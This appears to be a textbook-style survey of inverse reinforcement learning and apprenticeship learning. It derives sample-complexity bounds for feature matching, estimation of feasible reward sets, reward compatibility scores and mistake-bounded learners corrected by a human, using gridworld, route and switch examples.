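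Rolland and colleagues show that their rank test stays the same if we replace the entropy with any other strongly convex penalty on the policy. The test can therefore establish that two experts determine the reward, even though the reward we compute depends on which penalty we assume. They also point out that the result does not cover experts who take the best action except for occasional random mistakes. Those experts' action probabilities identify the best action but not how much better it is than the others.

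A more cautious learner could assume only that the expert takes better actions more often. The probabilities in B then give only the inequalities w₁ > w₂ > w₃. With k routes and no ties, the consistent weights form a k-dimensional cone that takes up 1/k! of the weight space, or about one part in 3.6 million when k = 10. If the expert always took the best of the 10 routes, the consistent weights would take up 1/10 of the space.

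## How many demonstrations it takes to match k features

To compute weights from an expert's action probabilities, we have to assume a model of why the expert varies its actions. Feature matching needs no such model, so the expert may randomise for any reason or make mistakes.

As noted earlier, a policy π whose feature expectations lie within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's also has a return within ε of the expert's, under any weight vector w of length at most one. The proof takes one line:

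|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ε,

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most one, and any such vector also has length at most one.

### The algorithm round by round

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs the transition probabilities, the features and an estimate of μ_E. It builds a pool of policies, starting from an arbitrary one. In each round, it finds the weights for which the expert outperforms the best policy in the pool by the largest margin, t, and adds an optimal policy for those weights. It stops when t is at most ε.

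The lead t is the distance from the expert's point to the nearest mixture of pooled policies, and the guessed weight vector w points from that mixture towards the expert's point.

Environment C has two switches, and the expert always turns on the first and turns on the second half the time, so μ_E = (1, 0.5). The algorithm starts with both switches off, at (0, 0). Its first guess at the weights points towards (1, 0.5), and the best policy for those weights turns on both switches. The mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1) closest to the expert is (0.75, 0.75), so the second guess points along (1, −1), and the best policy now turns on only the first switch. An equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, 0) matches the expert exactly, so the algorithm stops. The expert's behaviour is optimal only if w₂ = 0 and w₁ ≥ 0, and neither guess meets this condition.

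To bound the number of rounds, let d be the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture before a round. Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two feature expectation vectors are further apart than D = √k/(1 − γ). The new policy does at least as well as the expert under the guessed weights, and some geometry then shows that the distance after the round is at most

d × D / √(D² + d²).

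While d is above ε, each round therefore shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor. Abbeel and Ng conclude that the algorithm stops after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) )

rounds. We can remove the logarithm, because the distance shrinks faster while it is large. If d′ is the new distance, the inequality rearranges to 1/d′² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D², so D²/ε² = k/((1 − γ)²ε²) rounds are enough. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 6,400 rounds for 64 features. Abbeel and Ng stopped after 30 rounds in their driving simulations, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

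These bounds assume that each new policy is exactly optimal for the guessed weights. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, allow slightly suboptimal policies and still get a number of rounds that grows like k log k. In their quantum version, the time per round grows with √k instead of k, but its dependence on ε is much worse.

The learner can return the closest mixture, or a designer can inspect the pooled policies and choose one. If a mixture of many policies produces certain average feature values, a mixture of at most k + 1 of those policies can produce the same values, so the designer never has to inspect more than k + 1.

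### Where the factor of k comes from

The learner usually has to estimate μ_E by averaging the feature totals of m demonstrated trajectories. Real trajectories end, but this matters little: with γ = 0.9, cutting them off after 66 steps changes each total by less than 0.01. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner's return is within ε of the expert's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

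With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10. If we allow an error of ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 12,000 trajectories for k = 10 and about 100,000 for k = 64. Multiplying the number of features by 6.4 therefore multiplies the bound by about 8.4.

The proof starts with one feature. Multiplied by 1 − γ, its total lies between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m such totals misses the true mean by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). The chance that at least one of k features misses by more than τ is then at most 2k exp(−2τ²m). To push this below δ, we need

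m ≥ log(2k/δ) / (2τ²).

So far, k appears only inside the logarithm. But k errors of size τ can add up to a Euclidean distance of √k τ. Abbeel and Ng allow an estimation error of ε/2 and leave the other ε/2 for the stopping rule, so they need τ = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k). The number of demonstrations depends on 1/τ², which puts a factor of k in front of the logarithm.

Euclidean error can grow this fast. A total confined to an interval of length 1/(1 − γ) has variance of at most 1/(4(1 − γ)²), reached when it falls at each end with probability 1/2. If all k features reach this maximum, the root-mean-square distance between the estimate and μ_E is √k/(2(1 − γ)√m). Reducing this distance to ε/2 takes k/(ε(1 − γ))² trajectories, or 6,400 for k = 64. Abbeel and Ng's bound is about 16 times larger because their method of proof requires that many more trajectories to give a 95% guarantee.

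### Measuring the error one feature at a time

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced the factor k with a logarithm. They assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that each feature lies between −1 and 1. Their requirement is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is ε/3 if the features represent the reward exactly and there are no errors in planning or from truncated trajectories.

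The weights explain the difference. If their absolute values sum to at most one, then

|w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ the largest gap on any single feature,

because the worst w puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap. It is enough to estimate every feature to within a fixed tolerance, and we never convert to Euclidean distance. If w can be any vector of length one, it can instead put 1/√k on every feature, and k small gaps of size τ add up to √k τ. Such a vector can also produce rewards as large as √k, so a fixed ε becomes a stricter demand, relative to the range of rewards, as k grows.

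Abbeel and Ng's theorem already assumes that the absolute weights sum to at most one, so the same reasoning applies to their setting. Suppose a learner chooses the policy that minimizes the largest gap from the estimate on any feature. The expert's policy has a gap of at most the estimation error, so the chosen policy does too, and its gap from the true μ_E is at most twice that error. With features between 0 and 1, this gives m ≥ 2/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), which is Abbeel and Ng's bound without the factor k. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believed that their own analysis of the demonstrations also covered Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and they claimed no advantage over it on that point.

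With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the three requirements are approximately:

| Bound on the number of trajectories | k = 10 | k = 64 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 12,000 | 100,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Syed and Schapire | 10,800 | 14,100 | 19,100 |
| Smallest largest gap, features from 0 to 1 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,100 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of nine because Syed and Schapire use features with twice the range and divide the error into three parts instead of two. Two other lemmas, which have the same proof, differ by a factor of exactly k only because they measure error in different norms. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) gives 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε² samples for estimating every feature to within ε, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) gives 2k ln(2k/δ)/ε² for a Euclidean distance of ε.

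Syed and Schapire's algorithm treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the reward weights to make the learner perform as badly as possible relative to the expert. In each round, the learner plans for the current weights. The algorithm then shifts weight towards the features on which the learner lags furthest behind the expert. The number of rounds grows only with ln k.

Knowing the sign of every weight also lets the learner outperform the expert. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulation, the expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced the collisions. Syed and Schapire gave their algorithm the signs, with collisions and leaving the road as bad and speed as good, and it drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. If we don't know the signs, we can add the negative of every feature,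 which increases the logarithm by only about ln 2, but the learner then imitates the expert's faults too.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 square regions, with one indicator feature for each region. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had a 10% chance of a positive reward, so about six of the 64 weights were nonzero. The discount factor was 0.99.

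Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm once with all 64 features and once with only the features of the rewarded regions, without revealing how large the rewards were. It came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, and needed fewer with only the rewarded regions' features. A learner that copied the expert's action in every state it had seen, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. Two others fitted a single distribution over actions to each region and never reached the expert's level, because no policy of that form could. The algorithm's scores are somewhat inflated because they are for the best policy in the pool, which a learner can't identify without knowing the reward.

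For an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the theorem requires about 100,000 trajectories with 64 features and 6,600 with six. Part of the discrepancy comes from the kind of features. The agent is always in exactly one region, so every feature vector has length one, however many regions there are. A trajectory's vector of feature totals then has length at most 1/(1 − γ), and the mean squared distance between the estimate and μ_E is at most 1/(m(1 − γ)²). For a root-mean-square error of half the allowed ε, 400 trajectories are therefore enough, whether the grid is divided into 64 regions or 256.

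Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. If the feature vectors have bounded length and the weight vector has length at most W, the number of expert samples the learner needs is of order

W²/((1 − γ)²ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, with no separate dependence on k. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case. If each of the k weights can be as large as one, however, W can be √k, and the requirement is proportional to k again.

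### Smaller sets of candidate rewards

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step decisions in which the learner sees one good answer to each training question and has a finite list of candidate rewards. The number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. If the demonstrator is optimal, this number is proportional to 1/ε, whereas Syed and Schapire's bound is proportional to 1/ε².

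If we store 64 weights as 32-bit numbers, the list of possible rewards has 2^2048 entries and its logarithm is 2,048 bits, which is proportional to k. Syed and Schapire's bound corresponds to a list of 64 rewards, one for each feature, whose logarithm is 6 bits. This short list is enough for their bound because a learner that does as well as the expert on each feature separately also does as well on every weighted average of the features. Joshi and colleagues cannot use the short list because their faster rate relies on the demonstrator being optimal for one particular reward on the longer list.

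Demonstrators are often not optimal. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) recovers the 1/ε rate for arbitrary demonstrators if the learner may offer at least two candidate responses.

### When the learner doesn't know the transitions

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists as an advantage of Abbeel and Ng's approach that the number of demonstrations depends on the number of features, not the number of states. The gridworld has 16,384 states, and the theorem would give the same number of demonstrations if it had a million. The number of states doesn't affect the result because the learner already knows where every action leads. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates the transitions from the demonstrations instead, and the number of trajectories in their bound grows with the cube of the number of states.

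Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, prove that some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable without further assumptions. Their learner is given the exact reward, can act in the environment and can query the expert for an action in any state it visits. Even so, in some two-step environments it needs a number of rounds proportional to the number of states divided by ε. The learner can identify the good states from the reward, but it still has to learn which action leads to one from each starting state.

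Moulin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the transition probabilities are also linear in known features, but the learner then has to explore. If k features describe both rewards and transitions, their algorithm needs a number of interactions that grows with k³, and they prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of k. More demonstrations cannot replace this exploration in their setting, because the learner sees the features of what the expert did but not the actions.

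### Rewards that the features don't capture

Suppose the best linear reward differs from the true one by at most ε_R in any state. Replacing one with the other changes the return of any policy by at most ε_R/(1 − γ). The comparison involves two policies, the learner's and the expert's, so the guarantee weakens by at most

2ε_R/(1 − γ).

Syed and Schapire's theorem includes this term. Abbeel and Ng state the loss as O(ε_R), which leaves out the dependence on γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.02 per state can reduce the return by 0.4, out of a maximum of 10. More demonstrations do not reduce this loss.

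Adding features can reduce ε_R, the per-state gap between the linear reward and the true one, but it also increases the error from sampling. With 14,100 trajectories and γ = 0.9, Syed and Schapire's bound allows a sampling error of 0.87 for 10 features and 1 for 64, an increase of 0.13. The bound also includes 20 times ε_R, so going from 10 features to 64 lowers the bound if ε_R falls by more than about 0.006. Under Abbeel and Ng's bound, with 100,000 trajectories, ε_R would have to fall by about 0.033.

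The scale of the features matters even if the reward is exactly linear. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) points out that Abbeel and Ng implicitly assume we know the right scale. Suppose an expert driver never crashes and collects a total of 5 for staying in lane. The learner matches the lane total and has an expected 0.01 crashes, so its feature expectations are within 0.01 of the expert's. If lane-keeping has a weight of 1 and crashes have a weight of −1,000, the expert's return is 5 and the learner's is −5. The theorem still holds, because scaling these weights so that their absolute values sum to one shrinks the returns to about 0.005 and −0.005, but an error of 0.01 is then twice the expert's return.

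### What a match leaves open

The guarantee covers every admissible weight vector, including those under which the expert performs very badly, so a close match doesn't favour any of them. If an expert takes route 1 of 100 in environment B, a learner can match it perfectly by taking route 1, and the consistent weights remain as spread out as before. Abbeel and Ng found that most of the weights from their driving simulations made intuitive sense. But when the demonstration showed a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, the weights behind the selected policy included a small positive reward for collisions.

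The policy isn't determined either, because several policies can have the same feature expectations, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes. Suppose an expert in environment C turns on two switches half the time and neither the rest of the time. A learner that always turns on exactly one switch, chosen at random, has the same feature expectations, (0.5, 0.5). If both weights are 1, the expert's return is either 0 or 2, whereas the learner's is always 1. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that a learner should also copy the expert's attitude to risk and try to match the whole distribution of returns.

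A policy can match the expert on average and still perform poorly from a rare starting state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore states the goal as a close match from every starting state, a stronger condition than Abbeel and Ng's.

Neither condition guarantees that a learner will do well in a different environment. In the coin game, the coin is at the right-hand wall in 99% of levels. An expert who always gets the coin has feature expectations of (1, 0.99) for the coin and the wall, and an agent that always runs to the wall has (0.99, 1). The distance between them is 0.014, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.015 could settle on either policy. If the expert wants only the coin, running to the wall earns 0.01 less reward in this environment. In a new environment where the coin is never at the wall, a learner that runs to the wall would never get the coin, while the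 expert always would.

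## Estimating the whole feasible set from samples

Matching the expert's feature expectations doesn't determine which weight vectors are consistent with the expert's behaviour. Identifying them requires estimating the feasible set itself, and we need a way to measure the estimate's error.

Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance to measure how far the estimated set is from the true set. It is the largest gap between any reward in either set and the nearest reward in the other. Suppose there is only one weight, the true set runs from 0 to 1, and the estimate runs from 0 to 0.8. Every weight in the estimate is correct, but the true weight 1 is 0.2 away from the nearest estimated weight, so the distance is 0.2. We have to check both directions because an estimate containing only the zero reward would have no error if we measured gaps only from the estimate to the true set, and so would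 an estimate containing every reward if we measured only from the true set to the estimate.

The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their values at any state, action and step. Rewards must lie between −1 and 1, because two different cones that extend forever are infinitely far apart. An algorithm succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimated set is within Hausdorff distance ε of the true one.

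### A separate weight for every state and action

Metelli and colleagues begin with rewards that no features restrict. The environment has S states and A actions and runs for H steps without discounting. The reward may differ between steps, so k = SAH. The learner can pick any state, action and step and observe a random next state. For some problems, they prove, every algorithm needs an expected number of samples of order

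H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

This holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the samples are needed only to learn where actions lead. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, k is 8,000. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound, including its constants, is about 7 million samples. Doubling the number of states doubles k and nearly quadruples the bound.

The extra factor of S arises because the set contains so many rewards. As in the discounted case, every consistent reward is a shaping term, built from some function V of the state and step, minus penalties c on actions the expert never takes. If we use estimated transition probabilities with the same V and c, the reward changes by the error in the average of V over next states. For a single V, the learner would only have to estimate that average, but the set includes rewards for many different functions V, and some of them pick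 out exactly the next states whose probabilities the learner has got wrong. The learner therefore has to estimate the whole distribution over S next states for every state and action.

In the proof of the lower bound, the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, and each alternative action makes some of them slightly more likely and others slightly less. The number of such patterns is exponential in S, and different patterns give measurably different feasible sets, so identifying the right pattern requires information proportional to S.

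A simple algorithm matches the bound up to logarithmic factors by sampling every state, action and step equally often until its error bounds are small enough. A cleverer choice of where to sample therefore gains little in the worst case. Observing additional, imperfect experts doesn't remove the S² factor either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* proves a lower bound of order S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)²) for the discounted version of that problem.

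### Fewer weights can make the set less stable

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) includes a bound in which the logarithm of the number of small balls needed to cover the candidate parameters replaces S inside the brackets. If k bounded numbers describe the candidates, this logarithm is roughly proportional to k. Using few features can therefore reduce the term in brackets, but the factor SA outside them remains.

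Restricting the reward can also make the set much more sensitive to errors. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, each of which leads to one of two end states. The only features are indicators for the two end states, so k = 2. The expert's action leads to the first end state with probability 0.501, and the alternative leads there with probability 0.5, so the expert is optimal if w₁ ≥ w₂. If the learner estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, the estimated set contains the weights with w₁ ≤ w₂. The true set contains (1, −1), and the nearest point in the estimated set is (0, 0), so the Hausdorff distance is at least 1.

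If the reward could also depend on the action, adding 0.002 to the reward for the expert's action would make it optimal again, and the two sets would be close together. With only the two features, the learner needs about a million samples to tell 0.501 from 0.5, and that number grows without limit as the difference shrinks. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example for rewards that depend only on the state. They find similar jumps for rewards that must be the same at every step, and for rewards under which the expert's action must be better than the others by a fixed margin. In the last case, a small error can leave the estimated set empty.

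Komanduru and Honorio also study rewards that depend only on the state, which makes k = S, but they ask for much less. Their learner has to find just one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true transition probabilities. They assume that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to one, makes the expert's action beat every alternative by at least β. The learner succeeds if its estimates of the difference vectors are accurate to within β/2. This takes a number of samples of order

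k² log(kA),

if we hold everything else constant.

The bound requires that the agent can reach every state from the start in one step with probability at least α, and it is proportional to 1/α. The probabilities of reaching the k states add up to at most one, so α is at most 1/k, and the bound grows at least as fast as k³.

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves a lower bound of order k log k on the number of observed transitions. The proof constructs k problems with two actions each. The expert's action has the same effect in every problem, while the other action's effect differs slightly from problem to problem. Each problem comes with a reward that makes the expert optimal in that problem alone. Identifying one of k problems takes log k units of information, and each observed transition supplies only about 1/k of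 a unit.

The gap between the two results is very wide. In these k problems β² is about 1/(2k³), so the upper bound grows like k⁶ log k. We can't infer from either result how hard it is to estimate the whole set. Metelli and colleagues point out that the lower bound is for identifying a reward from a finite list.

### One unseen action

Linear Markov decision processes are a more promising setting for features because the same k features describe both the reward and the transitions. At each step, the probability of moving to s′ is φ(s, a) · ν(s′), where φ(s, a) is the feature vector and ν(s′) is an unknown vector of k numbers. The reward has a separate weight vector for each of the H steps, so it has kH weights in total.

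This avoids the instability in the example with two end states. The average of V over next states is now a weighted sum of the k features, so a small change in the reward weights can compensate for a small error in the transitions. If the learner knows the expert's policy, Lazzati and colleagues show that it can estimate the feasible set after exploring for a number of episodes of order

H⁵k/ε² · (k + log(1/δ)).

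The number of states doesn't appear. The gap between two rewards is the largest average difference that any policy would encounter, so states that are almost impossible to reach have little effect on it.

If the learner doesn't know the expert's policy, the number of queries it needs can again depend on the number of states, S. The current version of this result, in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), is that an algorithm that can reach any required accuracy sometimes needs at least S queries about the expert's action, whichever distance between sets we use. This is true even with one feature and one step.

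The proof uses the one-step problem described earlier. An expert who takes action a in every state is consistent with every weight from 0 to 1, while an expert who takes b in just one state is consistent only with 0. If the learner hasn't asked about some state, the expert might take b there, so the learner can't tell which of the two sets is right. The sets are a distance of 1 apart, so any estimate is at least 1/2 away from one of them.

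Allowing a learner to fail 5% of the time doesn't help much, because it still has to query about 95% of the states. If it can't choose the states and each demonstration shows one at random, it needs about three times as many demonstrations as there are states.

The linear structure restricts the rewards and the transitions, but not the expert's policy. The single weight must be consistent with the expert's choice in every state, so any one state can rule it out. Estimating the feasible set requires S samples even though k is 1. That requirement would be expected with a separate weight for each state and action, because k would then grow with the number of states.

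### Grading rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

The expert who takes b in one state out of a million is almost optimal under the weight 1, and loses only a millionth of the possible return. Under the weight −1, the same expert makes the wrong choice in all the other states. The feasible set excludes both weights, despite this difference.

Lazzati and colleagues propose giving each reward a score instead, equal to the highest achievable return under that reward minus the expert's return. The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero. In their example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. One candidate reward gives 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup, and another differs only in giving 0 for the muffin. Neither is feasible, but the first has a score of 0.01 and the second a score of 1. They call this framework reward compatibility,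 although a higher score means a less compatible reward.

Scores are comparable only between rewards of the same scale. If we multiply the second reward by 0.01, its score also falls to 0.01, even though it still treats the muffin as worthless. Limiting rewards to values between −1 and 1 doesn't fix this, because it still allows rewards that small.

The CATY-IRL algorithm computes the scores in two phases. First, it explores the environment without using any reward and collects enough data to estimate the highest achievable return under any reward proposed later. Then, given a reward, it estimates this highest return by planning and the expert's return by averaging over the demonstrations. The score is the first estimate minus the second, and the algorithm accepts the reward if the score is below a threshold. If both estimates are accurate to within ε/2, the score is accurate to within ε.

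The number of states disappears because the algorithm never has to know what the expert does in any particular state. It only needs the expert's return, which for linear rewards depends on the expert's feature expectations at each step. An action it hasn't seen in one state out of a million barely affects them. Up to logarithmic factors, the 2025 paper gives these bounds:

| What the k features describe | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
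|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a separate weight for each state, action and step) | H³SA/ε² · log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
| The reward only | H³k/ε² · log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
| The reward and the transitions | H³k/ε² · log(1/δ) | H⁵k/ε² · (k + log(1/δ)) |

Reward features reduce only the number of demonstrations needed. To reduce exploration as well, the features must also describe the transitions. In that case, doubling the number of features k doubles the bound on demonstrations and can quadruple the bound on exploration. Lazzati and colleagues conjecture that this quadratic growth in exploration is unavoidable. To score only a short list of N rewards, on the order of H²/ε² · log(N/δ) demonstrations are enough, whatever k is.

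The amount of exploration in the first row matches the lower bound of Metelli and colleagues for estimating the exact set. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can score all rewards with less exploration in such environments. Scoring rewards therefore requires as much exploration as estimating the set when there are no features to exploit.

If the learner can't explore, even unlimited demonstrations may not determine a reward's score. Suppose the expert always takes one action, and the other action might lead to either a rewarding state or a worthless one. The expert is optimal only if the other action leads to the worthless state, and we can't tell from the demonstrations whether it does. In such cases, Lazzati and colleagues calculate the best and worst scores that fit the data. So far, their method works only when there are few enough states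 to treat separately.

### What the threshold buys

Accepting every reward with a score of at most Δ enlarges the feasible set. For a fixed Δ above zero, we can estimate this larger set in Hausdorff distance without a sample for every state. Suppose our scores are accurate to within ε, where ε is smaller than Δ. A reward we accept might have a true score as high as Δ + ε. Scores are proportional to the scale of the reward, so multiplying the reward by Δ/(Δ + ε) brings its true score to at most Δ, and changes no reward value by more than ε/Δ. The same argument works in the other direction, so the estimated and true sets are within ε/Δ of each other.

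With Δ = 0.1, for example, scores accurate to within 0.01 give a Hausdorff distance of at most 0.1. The argument fails at Δ = 0, where the set can change abruptly.

This also limits a second theorem in the 2025 paper, which extends the requirement of S queries to experts who may fall short of the optimum by a known amount. The theorem is correct for algorithms that must reach any requested accuracy. But if the expert in the one-feature problem may fall short by up to 0.01 and there are a million states, the set for an expert who always takes a and the set for one who takes b once are only about 10^(−8) apart. A learner with any reasonable tolerance doesn't need to distinguish them.

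The threshold also controls which mistakes the learner makes. If it accepts only estimated scores up to Δ − ε, it never accepts a reward whose true score is above Δ, but it may reject some that are slightly below. If it accepts estimated scores up to Δ + ε, it keeps every reward whose true score is at most Δ, but it may also accept some that are slightly above. These guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

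### Replacing the set with its average

A learner acting in a new environment needs a single policy. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the centroid of the feasible set, the average of its rewards. Returns are linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for this average also has the smallest average loss across the set.

The full set is unbounded and has no average, so the centroid is computed under the prior mentioned earlier, which is uniform over rewards with bounded values and advantages. For a deterministic expert, the rescaled centroid gives a reward of 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in each state the expert visits.

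This follows from the general form of a consistent reward. Positive and negative shaping terms are equally likely, so they average to zero. The average penalty is the same for every unused action. For an entropy-regularised expert who visits every state, the centroid reward for each action is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking it.

The simple form assumes that we know how the expert's behaviour relates to its reward, that the uniform prior is reasonable, and that every state-action pair has its own weight. The last assumption matters most for a learner with k features. In the corridor, for example, no weighted sum of the features can reward stepping right from a cell without also rewarding stepping left from it. We could still average over the cone of consistent weights, but the result would depend on the features, and computing it would usually require numerical sampling.

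The centroid is easy to estimate if demonstrations cover all the states the expert visits. Suppose there are 100 such states, and a trajectory has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of including each one. About 7,600 trajectories are then enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% probability. The learner doesn't need to know the transitions, but it must see every state the expert visits, so in an environment with a million equally likely states the centroid has the same problem as the exact set.

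Lazzati and Metelli tested the method on 10×10 grids, transferring from one grid to another where the movement actions worked in reverse. In states the expert had visited, the agent tended to repeat the expert's actions. This makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but less so if it took them only to get somewhere.

### When to keep the exact set

The main argument for estimating the exact set is still that it postpones the arbitrary choice among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well. Metelli and colleagues argue that it also lets researchers study how hard the inverse problem is without the effects of a particular rule for choosing a reward.

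The set also shows where consistent weights disagree, which their average hides. Suppose an expert takes route 1 of three in environment B, and route 1 then closes. Some consistent weights favour route 2 and others favour route 3. A learner with the whole set can detect this disagreement and ask the expert which is better. The centroid gives both routes the same reward, just as it would if we knew that the expert was indifferent between them.

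The graded set preserves these disagreements too, since it contains the exact set. But someone has to choose the threshold and the scale of the rewards, and both choices affect which rewards the set includes. With a threshold of 0.01, it includes the reward under which the cake scores slightly higher than the muffin. Planning with that reward would produce a choice that the expert rejected.

Lazzati and colleagues also object that no algorithm can list the infinitely many rewards in the exact set. This is less of a problem in small environments, where a finite list of linear inequalities describes the set and a standard solver can search it. The exact set is also reasonable to use when we can read the expert's policy directly, for example because the expert is a program. If we have only demonstrations from a large environment, the exact set can depend on an action we have never seen, and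 scores are the safer choice.

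## How many demonstrations it takes when the task varies

More data from one environment can at best determine that environment's feasible set exactly. To shrink the set, we have to observe the expert on a different task.

Suppose an expert in environment B takes route 1 of three. We learn only that w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₃, which is true of a third of all weight directions. If route 1 then closes and the expert takes route 2, we also learn that w₂ ≥ w₃, and a sixth of the directions remain. Each task has its own feature polytope and therefore its own cone of consistent weights, and the true weights must lie in all of these cones. A new task shrinks the set of consistent weights if a boundary of its cone passes through the interior of that set. It can also constrain directions that earlier tasks left free.

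Some tasks add a known reward to the unknown one. If route 2 has a known bonus of 0.3 and the expert still prefers route 1, then w₁ ≥ w₂ + 0.3. The boundary of this half-space doesn't pass through the origin, so an observer can learn the scale of the weights as well as their direction from such tasks.

### A learner that is corrected after each mistake

Amin and colleagues study a learner that acts for a human in one task after another. The human has fixed weights w*, each between −1 and 1. Every task has its own environment and known reward weights R, and the human wants the policy that is best for w* + R. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a particular space, while w* covers courtesy to other drivers. The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the optimum by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the human demonstrates the right behaviour.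 Otherwise the learner receives no feedback.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains w*, starting with a ball of radius √k, and plans as if the ellipsoid's centre c were the true weight vector. Suppose it proposes a policy with feature expectations x, and the human responds with x*. Since this was a mistake, (w* + R) · (x* − x) > ε. But the learner preferred x, so (c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes R:

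(w* − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

A boundary through the centre of the ellipsoid splits it in two, and the learner now knows which half contains w*. It discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains.

A standard result in linear programming says that the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(k+1))) times the volume of the old one. The volume cannot shrink forever, because no cut removes a weight vector whose entries are all within ε/2 of those of w*. (Amin and colleagues scale the features so that the absolute values in x sum to at most one. Changing every weight by ε/2 therefore changes the value of x* − x by at most ε.) The ellipsoid always contains a ball of radius ε/4, and comparing this with the starting ball gives

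number of mistakes ≤ 2k(k + 1) log(4√k/ε),

which is O(k² log(k/ε)). One factor of k appears because volume in k dimensions scales with the kth power of length. The other appears because each cut removes only about 1/(2k) of the volume. With ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1,100 mistakes for 10 features and 121,000 for 100.

Amin and colleagues also prove that every learner makes on the order of k log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their hard case, each task offers a choice between one unit of feature j and nothing. An adversary sets the known reward so that the right choice depends on whether w_j is in the upper or lower half of the range still possible. The learner guesses wrong about half the time, and the range halves either way. Going through all k features causes about k/2 mistakes, and the adversary can repeat this about log₂(1/ε) times before the losses become too small to count.

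Most of the gap between the two bounds comes from using an ellipsoid. The learner could instead keep the exact set of weights it has not ruled out and plan for the centre of mass of this set. By a theorem of Branko Grünbaum, a cut through the centre of mass leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, or 63%, in any number of dimensions. The set starts as a cube with sides of length 2 and always contains a cube with sides of length ε/2, so the learner makes at most about 2.2k log(4/ε) mistakes. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. For 10 features and ε = 0.1, the learner makes at most about 80 mistakes, compared with 1,100 under the ellipsoid bound. However, the centre of mass of a set with many flat sides is much harder to compute than a new ellipsoid.

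These bounds also assume the human reveals exact feature expectations. If the human instead shows single trajectories, each should start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a trajectory from the usual starting point might never reach that state. The learner then collects a batch of them before each cut, and its mistake bound grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

### Tasks that the learner designs

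If the learner can design the tasks, the number of demonstrations need not depend on k. Amin and colleagues show this for an environment with k states that each have their own weight, plus a reference state with a reward of zero. In each of the k states, the human can stay forever or move permanently to the reference state. If the learner adds a task reward R_s to the unknown weight w_s, the human stays in state s when w_s + R_s is positive and leaves when it is negative. One demonstration of the whole policy therefore reveals the sign of this sum for all k states, and the learner then sets each R_s to test the midpoint of the remaining range for w_s. Seven demonstrations are enough to find every weight to within 0.01, whether k is 10 or 1,000.

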